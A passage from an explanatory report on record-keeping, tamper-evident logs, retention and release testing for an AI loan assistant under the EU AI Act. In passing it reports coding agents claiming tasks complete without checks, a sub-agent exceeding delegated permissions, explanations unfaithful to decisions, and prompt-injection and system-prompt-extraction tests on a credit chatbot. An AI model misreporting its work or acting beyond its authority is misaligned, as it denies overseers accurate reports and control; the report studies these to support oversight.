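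The conventions are still unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, which had no official release as of August 21. *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進* (Fngi, 2026) still described them as in development on October 8. Fngi warns that when an update renames an attribute, a dashboard that filters on the old name can lose part of its data without showing an error. The lender should therefore record which version of the conventions it uses, convert attribute names to one form before storage, and regularly check that the number of traces matches the number of applications.

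Suppliers are adopting the format anyway. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that exports traces from its API and agents to customers' own tools. Adding the conventions to each new framework takes substantial engineering time, but *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (OpenTelemetry, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents did much of that work for engineers to review. The lender can reasonably use the conventions now, because converting attribute names later is easier than recovering data it didn't record.

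### Why a replay cannot replace the record

If a team stores only the application and the release hash, running the assistant again after a complaint may produce a different answer, even with the same release and the same input.

Storing the seed, the number that starts the random draw of tokens, helps reproduce an output, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely to return same result".

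Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but batching and hardware can still change the token scores. They can alter the order in which the server adds numbers, and that order affects the sum because computers round after each addition. In arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues from different text.

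Even a small chance of variation in each token adds up over a long answer. If each token has an independent probability p of coming out differently, an answer of n tokens repeats exactly with probability (1 − p)^n. For 500 tokens, this is 61% when p = 0.1% and less than 1% when p = 1%. These values of p are illustrative. Two answers with different wording may still contain the same recommendation.

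The supplier may also have changed the model. If changes come at random times, at the average rate of 0.86 a year that Chauvin and colleagues found, the chance of at least one in the five months between decision and complaint is 1 − e^(−0.86 × 5/12), or about 30%. The tools' results change too, since a credit-file lookup in June returns the applicant's debts in June rather than those at the time of the decision.

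The lender therefore has to store the output and the effective input, which is the exact text that reached the model after the software added the system prompt, retrieved passages and tool results, and cut anything that did not fit. A log of only the users' messages would have looked normal during the Claude Code fault that deleted the assistant's earlier reasoning.

The system prompt is the same for all 20,000 applications, so the lender can save space by storing it once under its hash and keeping only the variable parts with each event. If the lender also records a hash of the complete text, an engineer can later confirm that they have reassembled it correctly.

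Reruns are still useful as experiments. If the lender runs the stored input 20 times on the same model and gets 11 recommendations to decline, the original recommendation was largely a matter of chance. That might persuade the lender to reconsider the case, but it cannot establish what the assistant did in January.

### Agents that delegate and act

The lender's assistant only makes recommendations. If the lender lets it request missing documents, change applications and send letters, the record has to cover who allowed each action and whether it took effect.

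Tallam describes a chain of authority in which a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent, which calls a tool. Existing authorisation systems usually reduce this chain to the most recent caller. In Tallam's design, each delegation can only narrow the permissions, and an agent's effective authority is the intersection of the permissions along the chain, excluding any that have expired.

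Suppose a reviewer may read credit files, edit applications and send letters. The reviewer gives a planning agent permission to read files and send letters, and the planning agent gives a sub-agent permission to read files. The intersection of these three sets of permissions contains only reading files, so that is all the sub-agent may do. If the sub-agent sends a letter, a log of the full chain shows that it had no authority to, while a log of only the last caller shows just that one of the lender's own agents sent a letter.

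OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include an agent's ID, name and version, and the lender could use the version field for its release hash. These fields don't show what the agent was allowed to do, so the lender has to log the permissions as well. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a more specific requirement from the security organisation OWASP. When an agent takes a security-critical action on its own initiative, the audit log should include the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome of the decision.

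Records are harder to assemble when an action involves another company. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that no shared mechanism exists for combining evidence from several organisations. If the lender's agent asks a credit bureau to correct a file, the lender should at least store the bureau's transaction number, so that staff at both companies can find the same event.

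The outcome matters because a request for an action does not prove that the action happened. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) examined 45 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Of 3,548 requested file changes, 40 (1.1%) never succeeded, and a log of requests alone would have shown them as done. The paper suggests recording each change as "proposed", then marking it "acknowledged", "rejected" or "timed out". For a letter to an applicant, the lender should record both the agent's request and the mail system's confirmation.

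An agent's own report of success is even weaker evidence. In the same sessions, the agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files, and for 186 of them (57.8%) no test or other check took place between the edit and the claim. The work may well have been correct. The sample is small and limited to coding, so the percentage might be very different for loan applications. But these unchecked claims are a good reason to record an agent's claims and the independent checks in separate fields.

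Khan and K S also looked for sessions that continued earlier ones, and found 24 linked pairs by matching the files that the sessions used. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only six of those pairs, and the median gap before an agent reused a file was 8.8 days. If one agent prepares a case and another picks it up a week later, the lender should link the two sessions by the case and document IDs.

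The same caution applies to a model's stated reasoning. The model generates its explanation token by token, just as it generates the decision, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the decision's cause. In the sample trace, the assistant gave the debt ratio as its reason, but the applicant's postcode might also have affected the recommendation without being mentioned. The explanation is still worth storing because the lender sends it to the applicant and it can expose obvious errors, such as the missing income. To test whether the ratio was decisive, the lender has to change the income in the stored input, keep everything else the same, and compare the recommendations over many runs.

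### The argument for interaction traces

Events 10 and 11 of the sample trace are about a person. Many logging systems leave such events out, and *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this makes them inadequate for high-risk work. According to the paper, many serious failures arise between people and AI, when nobody is sure who is responsible, a reviewer has no real chance to object, or a misunderstanding goes uncorrected. Records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions do not capture these failures. The paper proposes a minimum trace with six elements, which the lender could apply as follows.

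| Element | In the lender's trace |
|---|---|
| Authority transitions | The time at which the case passes from the assistant to a reviewer, or back |
| Declared and observed role | The assistant's official role as an adviser, compared with how often reviewers check its work |
| Oversight checkpoints | What the reviewer saw and could change before deciding |
| Repair episodes | A correction to the income figure and the new calculation that follows |
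| Grounding signals | Signs that reviewer and assistant worked from the same facts, such as an opened payslip |
| Final decision ownership | The person responsible for the refusal |

The paper illustrates the scheme with an invented hiring process and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. These examples show that such failures can happen, but not how common they are.

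The paper's legal claim goes further than the text of the Act. It considers system-level logs insufficient under Article 12, but that article requires the names of the people who verify results only for remote biometric identification. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more cautious and relies mainly on Article 14, on human oversight. It accepts that a bare log may meet part of the recording duty, but notes that it can still fail to show whether effective oversight was possible. This argument is more convincing because a supervisor who asks whether R-17 could have caught the missing income needs to know what was on the screen, whichever article the question falls under.

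Storage costs much less than reviewers' time. Two more 4 kB events per application would add 160 MB a day, or 17%. Requiring a ten-second written comment on each of the 20,000 applications would take reviewers about 56 hours a day, roughly the work of seven people. If only the 400 overturned recommendations needed a comment, the total would be 67 minutes.

Employers can also use the same records to monitor staff. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tracing tool, partly to meet Article 12. The company's logs identify the customer organisation but not the individual user. The company left this gap because identifying individuals would have required changes to the login and logging systems and might have conflicted with data privacy.

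The lender can reduce this conflict by logging a code such as R-17 and letting only a few people match codes to names, for example after a complaint. It should also be careful about how managers use the data. If they rank reviewers by time spent, such as R-17's 45 seconds on this case, or by the number of payslips opened, reviewers will learn to open payslips without reading them, and the record will lose its value as evidence of oversight.

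On balance, the lender should record the handover, what the reviewer saw, the decision, any correction and the person responsible. Its software can capture most of this automatically. The role the assistant plays in practice is a matter of interpretation. If reviewers uphold 98% of its recommendations, they may be careless, or the assistant may be accurate. An occasional study of a sample of cases would be a better way to assess that role than a field in every trace.

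### What Traccia records

Traccia, a commercial platform, builds on OpenTelemetry. *TRACCIA* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the platform's developers, demonstrates it on an AI loan-approval assistant, an example unusually close to the lender's case.

The developer adds one start-up command that registers the assistant and declares it high-risk. Traccia then intercepts calls to common model libraries and records the model's name, response time and token counts. Before the model call, one filter blocks attempts to manipulate the model, and another replaces personal details such as email addresses with placeholders. Each filter records its decision in a span. After the recommendation, Traccia adds the session, the risk class, hashes of the input and output, and whether the user was told that AI was involved. A reviewer's identity, decision and comments go into a separate set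 of governance records. Customers can export everything as a package that links each record to articles of the AI Act.

This covers a large part of the field list, including the human decision. Some of the settings deserve attention, though:

- Traccia records at most ten levels of nested spans by default, to stop a runaway loop from filling the memory. Deeply nested sub-agents could exceed that limit.
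- It deletes raw traces on a schedule that depends on the customer's billing plan, so the lender must make sure that its plan covers at least six months.
- If the lender keeps only the hash of an input, it can confirm that a copy is genuine but cannot recover a lost original.

Naik and colleagues describe the platform as an observer that does not affect the application's performance. This is a design goal, so the lender should measure the overhead by running the same 1,000 loan applications with tracing on and off and comparing response times, including the slowest ones. It should measure the filters separately because they run before the model call and can delay it.

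### Full capture, sampling or metadata

Complete traces take up little space. The lender logs 0.96 GB a day, or roughly 176 GB over 183 days (about the six-month minimum), which fits on an ordinary laptop. Scanned documents would add 20 GB a day at 1 MB per application, or 3.7 TB over the same period, but the lender probably keeps them in its loan files anyway and needs only a reference in the trace.

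To save space or protect privacy, many companies keep only a random sample of traces, or only metadata such as times, names and token counts.

| Approach | Storage over 183 days | What the lender could not find out |
|---|---|---|
| Full capture | 176 GB | What caused the model's output, what the reviewer was thinking, and what happened inside the supplier's servers |
| Random sample of 5% | 9 GB | Anything about a particular application, in 19 cases out of 20 |
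| Metadata only | About 35 GB | Which income the model used, what the policy text said and what reason the assistant gave |

The metadata figure assumes the ratio that Khan and K S measured in their coding sessions, where a log without content took up 20% as much space as the raw transcripts. A company might prefer such a log to avoid storing credentials. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 raw records, from 16 of the 45 sessions, and none in the log without content.

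Sampling works well for measuring rates. A 5% sample contains 1,000 applications a day, of which reviewers would normally overturn about 20. If the new release raised that to about 30, or 3%, the lender would probably notice within a few days. But the applicant who complains in June has a 95% chance of not being in the sample, and *ComplianceAtlas* treats sampling-only logging as a compliance gap.

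A lender that keeps records of every declined application but only a sample of the rest faces two problems. First, tracing software often decides whether to keep a trace when the trace begins, before anybody knows the outcome, so the lender would have to hold every trace until it decides on the application. Second, if an applicant alleges discrimination, the lender has to compare that case with similar applications it approved, and it would have discarded many of those records.

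For the loan assistant, 176 GB is a small amount to store, and it is worth storing so that the lender can answer such complaints. The lender should capture every application in full and store the content separately from the metadata, with stricter access. It could reasonably sample the traces of a chatbot that only explains the application form, because a wrong answer there is easier to correct and few people will ask about one conversation months later.

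## Protecting the records and deciding how long to keep them

The trace of application LN-20417 shows that reviewer R-17 upheld the refusal without opening the payslips. This reflects badly on the lender, which holds the only copy of the log. An administrator could edit event 11 to read "payslips opened", delete both reviewer events, or add a second reviewer's approval and date it January 14. The lender could also have built a review screen that never recorded such events.

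Access permissions and write-once storage make it harder to edit, delete or backdate an entry, but outsiders still have to trust whoever administers these controls. The cryptographic methods below let an outsider detect such changes by calculation, but they help much less with events that nobody recorded.

### Hash chains

In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash. Khan and K S use the formula hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the new event, ‖ joins two inputs end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function with a 32-byte output. If someone edits event 11, its hash and every later hash change, up to the newest one, called the head. Deleting an event has the same effect. Their prototype checks about 126,000 events per second, so it could check the lender's 240,000 daily events in about two seconds.

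However, an administrator who edits event 11 can just as quickly recalculate all the later hashes and end up with a valid chain. Only someone who kept an earlier head would notice, so the lender has to give its heads to someone it does not control.

This idea is much older than today's AI products. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking documents by their hashes in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) credits Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey's 1999 work on secure audit logs. In their design, the computer changes the key after each entry and destroys the old one, so an intruder cannot forge entries from before the break-in.

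Proving a single entry in a chain also requires disclosing every entry after it. To connect event 11 to the day's head, the lender would have to show an auditor all the later events, including other applicants' incomes and debts.

### A four-entry Merkle tree

A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle devised in the late 1970s, solves this by hashing each entry, then repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, remains. In a toy example, the hash of an entry is its remainder after division by 97, and the hash of a pair (a, b) is the remainder of 2a + 3b after division by 97.

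The four entries come from the declined application: net income of 2,450, existing debt payments of 610, a new payment of 420 and a loan of 13,500.

| Step | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 2,450 and 610 | 420 and 13,500 |
| Entry hashes | 25 and 28 | 32 and 17 |
| Pair hashes | 2×25 + 3×28 = 134, remainder 37 | 2×32 + 3×17 = 115, remainder 18 |
| Root | 2×37 + 3×18 = 128, remainder 31 | |

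Suppose somebody later changes the income to 2,850. Its hash becomes 37, the left pair's hash becomes 61 and the root becomes 79. An auditor who wrote down the original root, 31, will see that it has changed.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry belongs to the tree. To prove the payment of 420, the lender supplies the entry and two hashes, 17 and 37. The auditor calculates 32 from the entry, combines it with 17 to get 18, and combines 37 with 18 to get 31. This lets the auditor check the payment without seeing the applicant's income.

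A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. When the log held just the first two entries, its root was 37. To prove that the four-entry log still begins with those entries, the lender supplies 18, and the auditor again combines 37 and 18 to get 31. Proofs for other tree sizes work the same way but can require a few more hashes.

The toy function offers no security, because an income of 2,547 also gives 25. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Real trees also label entries and pairs differently before hashing them, so nobody can pass off a pair's hash as an entry's.

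Each extra level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold, so 18 levels are enough for 262,144 entries. An inclusion proof for one of the lender's 240,000 daily events therefore needs at most 18 hashes, or 576 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Proofs for all 12 events of an application take up less than 7 kB. The whole tree has about 480,000 hashes, or 15 MB, which adds 1.6% to the day's log.

### Publishing the tree head

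A signed tree head contains the root, the number of entries, the time and a digital signature. The lender signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

The best-known use of this design is Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. Domain owners can then spot certificates that were wrongly issued for their domains. Ben Laurie, Eran Messeri and Rob Stradling set out version 2.0 in 2021. Beshane acknowledges that such earlier work rules out any claim to have invented Merkle proofs or signed roots.

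The lender could send a head every hour to its external auditor and a time-stamping service. The head contains no personal data. R-17 decided the case at 10:32, so the head sent at 11:00 covers that decision. An administrator could change the record undetected during those 28 minutes, but any later change would be detectable. The heads also limit backdating, because an approval added in June cannot be part of a tree whose root the auditor received in January.

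A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to the supervisor. Each log would pass every check when examined alone. The auditor and supervisor can detect the fraud only if they compare the heads of their logs, or if both require a signature from the same witness. The witness is an outside party that signs a new head only after checking that it is consistent with the previous one.

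The auditor also has to obtain the public key separately. Beshane's verification program never accepts a key just because it is stored beside the signature, since a forger could replace both. For records kept for years, the lender should note which algorithms it used and re-sign old heads before an algorithm becomes weak.

### False and missing entries

An inclusion proof shows that an entry was in the log when the lender published the head and that nobody has changed it since. The entry may still be false. The assistant's income figure of €2,450 was wrong when the software logged it, but its inclusion proof is still valid. If the review screen recorded "payslips opened" every time the page loaded, those entries would also have valid proofs, even if nobody had opened the payslips.

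A proof also doesn't show that the log is complete, because an event that was never logged leaves no trace in the tree. No measure fully solves this problem, but several make omissions riskier for the operator.

Sequence numbers expose some missing log entries. If the log contains entries 81, 82 and 84, somebody has to explain what happened to 83. The numbers should come from a program other than the one writing the log, such as a loan system that receives applications, because a program that fails to log an event can also fail to number it, leaving no gap in the sequence.

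The lender can give each applicant a signed receipt stating that it recorded the application under a certain number. The applicant can later demand the entry and its inclusion proof. Few people will, but the lender can't predict who. If a random 1% of applicants check and the lender has left out 50 records, the chance that nobody notices is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With 500 missing records, it falls below 1%. Receipts are much better at deterring systematic omission than at protecting one inconvenient case.

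Another measure is to write the record before the action takes effect. The mail system could hold each letter until it receives proof that the decision is in the log. This works only if there is no other way to send the letter.

Reconciliation means comparing the log with records that other organisations keep. If each application involves one credit-file lookup and the credit bureau bills for 20,000 lookups, the log should contain 20,000 applications. If it contains 19,994, six are missing, and matching transaction numbers will show which. Comparing every record is better than checking a sample, since a random check of 100 applications would have only a 3% chance of including one of the six.

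### What a durable receipt costs

A receipt is of little use if the record behind it can be lost. When a program writes to a file, the operating system often holds the data in memory before writing it to disk, and a power failure during that time can erase it. The program can wait until the data has reached the disk, but this takes longer. Beshane built a prototype, RuntimeGuard-AI V2, to measure the difference.

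The prototype checks each request against a fixed policy, gives the decision the next sequence number and appends a record to the log. It then signs a receipt that identifies the request and the record and shows whether the record is durable. In "buffered" mode, the receipt marks the record as not durable. In the two synchronised modes, the prototype sends a receipt only after the operating system confirms that it has written the data to storage.

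If the program fails to write a record, it stops accepting requests, because continuing would leave a gap in the records. After a crash, it discards an incomplete final record but will not start if an earlier record is damaged or missing. A separate program groups the records into signed Merkle trees, each linked to the previous one.

Beshane ran 20 rounds of 1,000 requests for each combination of settings on an Apple M4 Pro computer. These are the medians for four parallel workers and 2,048-byte prompts.

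| Mode | Median latency | Slowest 1% took at least | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.0009 ms | 0.003 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Signed record, buffered | 0.14 ms | 0.24 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed record, data synchronised | 16.0 ms | 34.0 ms | 240 |
| Signed record, fully synchronised | 16.0 ms | 29.7 ms | 244 |

Nearly all the overhead comes from waiting for the disk, which cuts throughput by a factor of more than 110. Extra workers do not help, because only one can write at a time. Synchronised throughput stayed near 243 requests per second with one, four or eight workers, while the median wait rose from about 4 ms to 16 ms and then 32 ms. The tree takes little time to build or check. Building and signing one for 100,000 records took 97 ms, and checking an inclusion proof took 0.004 ms.

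The slow modes are fast enough for the lender, whose 240,000 events a day average fewer than three per second. The assistant's part of the sample trace has nine events and takes six seconds, and synchronised writing would add 36 to 144 ms at the measured speeds. A chatbot that handles thousands of requests per second would need to use several logs or write many records to disk at once. Failed writes need more thought than speed, because if the lender copies the prototype's rule, a full disk will stop the assistant and the applications will wait for human reviewers.

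These figures come from one machine and one simple policy, with no network and no language model. Beshane rebuilt RuntimeGuard-AI because its released prototype did not reproduce the performance claims in an earlier paper. Beshane acknowledges that the new system cannot prove that a model ran and does not verify the model names, user names or times that other programs supply. Someone who controls the signing key can create two versions of history, and somebody could restore the whole log to an older valid state or bypass the recording step. Beshane does not claim that the system satisfies the AI Act.

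### Erasing data from a log that nobody may alter

The lender must keep its logs for minimum periods, but data-protection law limits how long it may keep the personal data in them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to process no more personal data than it needs and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to erasure. The exceptions include data the company needs to meet a legal obligation under EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

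If the rejected applicant asks for erasure two months after the decision, the lender can probably refuse. Before December 2027 it cannot base the refusal on the AI Act's logging duty, so it would have to rely on financial-services law or a possible legal claim. Even after that date, the logging duty may not justify a refusal, because the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other EU law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. That minimum also doesn't justify keeping everything for ten years.

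Erasure seems incompatible with a log in which any deletion breaks the proofs. Four techniques reduce the conflict, although none removes it entirely.

**Separating content from proof.** The tree contains only hashes, and the lender stores the content elsewhere so that it can be deleted. A plain hash can still reveal deleted content. If an entry consists only of a monthly income below €10,000 in whole euros, a computer can hash every possible value in a fraction of a second and find the match. The lender should therefore add a long random number, called a salt, to each entry before hashing it, and delete the salt with the content. The remaining hash may still be personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. An auditor who sees only a salted hash probably cannot identify anyone, but the lender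 may be able to while it can link the hash to an application number.

Encrypting each application with its own key and later destroying that key makes the data unreadable in every backup at once, provided that no backup contains the key. The 20,000 keys for a day's applications take up 640 kB. The GDPR does not define erasure, and Austria's data-protection authority accepted in 2018 that a company could erase data by making it anonymous. Encrypted data without a key may not count as anonymous, because a copy of the key may survive or somebody may one day break the encryption. It is safer to delete the encrypted data too, when the backups are next routinely replaced.

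With tiered retention, the lender can keep complete traces in its working systems for some months, then move them to a restricted archive and finally delete them. This fits well with the GDPR's rule that personal data be kept no longer than necessary. However, the rule doesn't specify how long each stage should last, and a supervisor may disagree with the lender's choice.

An access log, which records who opened which trace and why, helps expose an employee who reads hundreds of files without a reason. Keeping this log does not entitle the lender to keep data longer. The log also records employees' behaviour, so it needs its own retention period, and employment law in some countries may restrict its use.

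Whichever techniques the lender uses, it should log each deletion as a new entry with the date, the rule that required it and the sequence numbers of the affected entries. An auditor who finds content missing can then tell a scheduled deletion from a suspicious one.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A lawsuit can override a retention schedule, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. The New York Times had sued the company in December 2023 for copying its articles to train AI models, and other news organisations followed. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles for users, but OpenAI was deleting some of the chats that contained the evidence. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes a policy of removing chats from the company's systems within 30 days of a user deleting them, unless the company has legal or security reasons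 to keep them.

In January 2025 the news organisations asked the court to stop the deletions. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not said whether it would keep such data without a court order. The resulting *Order* (Wang, 2025) of May 13 required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

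OpenAI asked for reconsideration, and Wang refused three days later. At a hearing on May 27, the judge called the order "not forever" and said the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he reasoned that it was a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

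The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most companies that used OpenAI's models through its API. It did not affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or API customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose data OpenAI never stores. If the lender had used the API on ordinary terms, OpenAI would have had to keep the logs containing its applicants' data. OpenAI stored the preserved data separately and gave access only to a small legal and security team.

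OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except data from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to a list of web domains.

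For more than four months, the order also covered chats that Europeans had deleted. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations applies only to obligations under EU or member-state law, so an American court order does not qualify. The exception for legal claims might apply, but it is debatable whether it covers the chats of millions of people unconnected to the case.

The dispute then moved from keeping logs to handing them over. The news organisations had asked for 120 million chats and accepted 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then refused to produce all 20 million, and Wang ordered it to. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) reports that the district court upheld the order for the de-identified logs on January 5, 2026. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says it complied, removed or masked private information and restricted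 copying. The version it delivered in December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI supplied one with fewer redactions in January. In March the judge ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

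In July the news organisations asked the court to sanction OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that the company kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order. By their account, it had to replace more than a million chats in the sample because the originals were gone, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not readily search its logs when it already had tools for searching them. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, report that this last allegation is based on an OpenAI employee's recent deposition. OpenAI rejects the allegations. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) summarises its reply, in which the company says it spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars producing evidence.

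OpenAI has since used the sample in its own defence. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the case was awaiting a summary judgment ruling as of November 2.

Twenty-four verbatim outputs in 20 million chats is 1.2 per million. If the missing chats resembled the surviving ones, a million of them would contain about one verbatim output, and replacing them would hardly matter. But if people who copied articles were more likely to delete their chats, the missing million could contain far more. A Merkle tree could show that nobody had altered the 20 million surviving chats, but it could not recover the text of the missing ones.

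The case is a reason for the lender to build a legal hold, a function that suspends deletion for selected records. OpenAI told the court that it had no existing way to preserve only the chats that referred to the plaintiffs' content, and it then had to keep everything. A lender that can preserve only the records for particular applications, dates or releases has a better chance of persuading a court to accept a narrower requirement.

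### A retention schedule for the lender

The schedule below assumes that applicants have three years to bring a claim under national law. It adds three months because the lender may not hear of a claim until after the deadline. If financial-services law requires a longer period, that period applies instead.

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging logs without applicants' data | 30 days | Engineers rarely need them for longer |
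| Complete traces, with the payslips and forms they refer to | 7 months in the working store, then in a restricted archive until 39 months after the decision | Six-month minimum with a margin, then possible claims |
| List that matches reviewer codes to names | 39 months after the reviewer's last decision | Identifies the reviewer if there is a claim |
| Release manifests, prompts, lending policies and evaluation results | 10 years after the system enters service or 39 months after the release's last use, whichever is later | The AI Act's ten-year rule for technical documentation, and the need to interpret old traces |
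| Entry hashes and Merkle trees | As long as the traces they cover | Proofs for those traces |
| Signed tree heads | 10 years | No personal data and very little storage |
| Access log | 12 months | Detects misuse without tracking staff for years |
| Records under a complaint, investigation or legal hold | Until it ends, with a review every three months | Evidence for that case, stored with its own inclusion proofs |
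| Copies at the model's supplier | None, or 30 days at most, by contract | The lender has its own record |

The payslips need the same period as the traces, because the lender cannot recover a deleted payslip from its hash.

At 0.96 GB a day, 39 months of traces take up about 1.1 TB, which is easy to store. The lender will find it harder to justify keeping approved applications for that long, since few of those applicants will ever complain. Its best argument is that it needs them for comparison if a rejected applicant alleges discrimination. If a smaller set without names is enough for that comparison, the lender should delete the rest sooner.

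## Evaluating each release and publishing the results

Under this schedule, the lender keeps each release's evaluation results for at least ten years. An auditor who opens them in year eight will want to know what the lender tested, how the release performed and why somebody approved it. Whether the auditor can find this in the file depends mostly on choices the lender makes before it runs the first test.

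### From a list of failures to a decision

The lender starts by listing the failures it wants to catch, many of which come from complaints and overturned recommendations. It also lists the failure in application LN-20417, which did not show up in the overturn rate because reviewer R-17 upheld the mistake. An evaluation can easily miss a failure that nobody listed. For example, OpenAI's excessively agreeable GPT-4o update had passed the company's tests. For each failure, the lender chooses test cases and a threshold for its release gate.

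| Failure | Test cases | The gate blocks the release if |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers overturn more recommendations | 3,000 recent applications | the results do not rule out a rise of one percentage point |
| The model misses income from a second job | 300 applications from people with several jobs | any income figure is wrong |
| The recommendation depends on a protected characteristic | 500 pairs of applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's name | the two recommendations differ more often than in repeated runs of one application |
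| Hidden instructions in a document change the outcome | 200 payslips with planted instructions | more than 4% of the attacks succeed |

The sizes of the last two sets follow *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), which audited an advisory chatbot in the AI Act's creditworthiness category. In its 200 attacks, 23% of attempts to extract the system prompt and 8% of attempts to obtain prohibited advice succeeded. In 500 queries that varied only what they implied about the user's age, income or background, three of eight measured features of the advice changed significantly. The strongest effects were on how the chatbot framed risk and how firmly it made recommendations.

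The Act requires "appropriate levels" of robustness without giving a number. Paul and Nandy calculate the required pass rate as

τ_deploy = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)

where τ_baseline is the level that the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop it will tolerate, and τ_floor is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard. Suppose the lender claimed that its assistant resists 97% of attacks, tolerates a drop of one point and uses a floor of 95%. A new release must then resist 96%, which gives the 4% limit in the table. The lender records all three numbers with their sources, so that an auditor can dispute them.

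The floor matters most over several releases. Without one, a lender that compares each release only with the previous one could see its score fall from 97% to 96%, 95% and then 94%, with every release passing. With a floor of 95%, the release at 94% fails. The overturn rate can rise gradually in the same way, so the lender should also compare each new release with a fixed reference release.

The lender has to set its thresholds before it sees the results. Someone who already knows that the new release produced 25 extra overturned recommendations can easily justify a limit of 30. If the lender records the thresholds in its event log before the results are known, the next signed tree head will prove that the thresholds came first.

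The lender then runs the old and new releases on the same cases in the same week. Reusing the old release's score from last spring would save money, but the reviewers may have become stricter since then, or the supplier may have changed the model.

Software can apply the thresholds automatically. A named manager may need the power to override the gate, for example to ship an urgent security fix, and should have to record the reason. The lender also has to keep records of failed runs. If a gate wrongly passes a bad release 5% of the time, engineers who keep rerunning the test on fresh cases have a 23% chance of getting that release through within five attempts (1 − 0.95⁵). A second attempt should therefore require a changed release, or a larger test that the lender planned in advance.

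### How many cases the lender needs

The usual formula for the number of cases per release needed to detect a rise in the overturn rate from 2% to 3% is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value of z_α depends on how often the lender accepts a false alarm, and z_β on the test's power, which is the chance of detecting a real rise. The lender looks only for a rise, so it uses a one-sided test. With 5% false alarms and 80% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842:

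n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01² ≈ 3,010

Small rises take many cases to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.5% would take about 10,900 cases per release.

With 3,000 cases per release, the lender should expect 60 overturned recommendations from the old release and 90 from a new one with a 3% overturn rate. The difference of 30 has a standard deviation of about 12. A gate that blocks the new release at 20 or more extra overturned recommendations would catch about 80% of such releases, and the rest would reach applicants.

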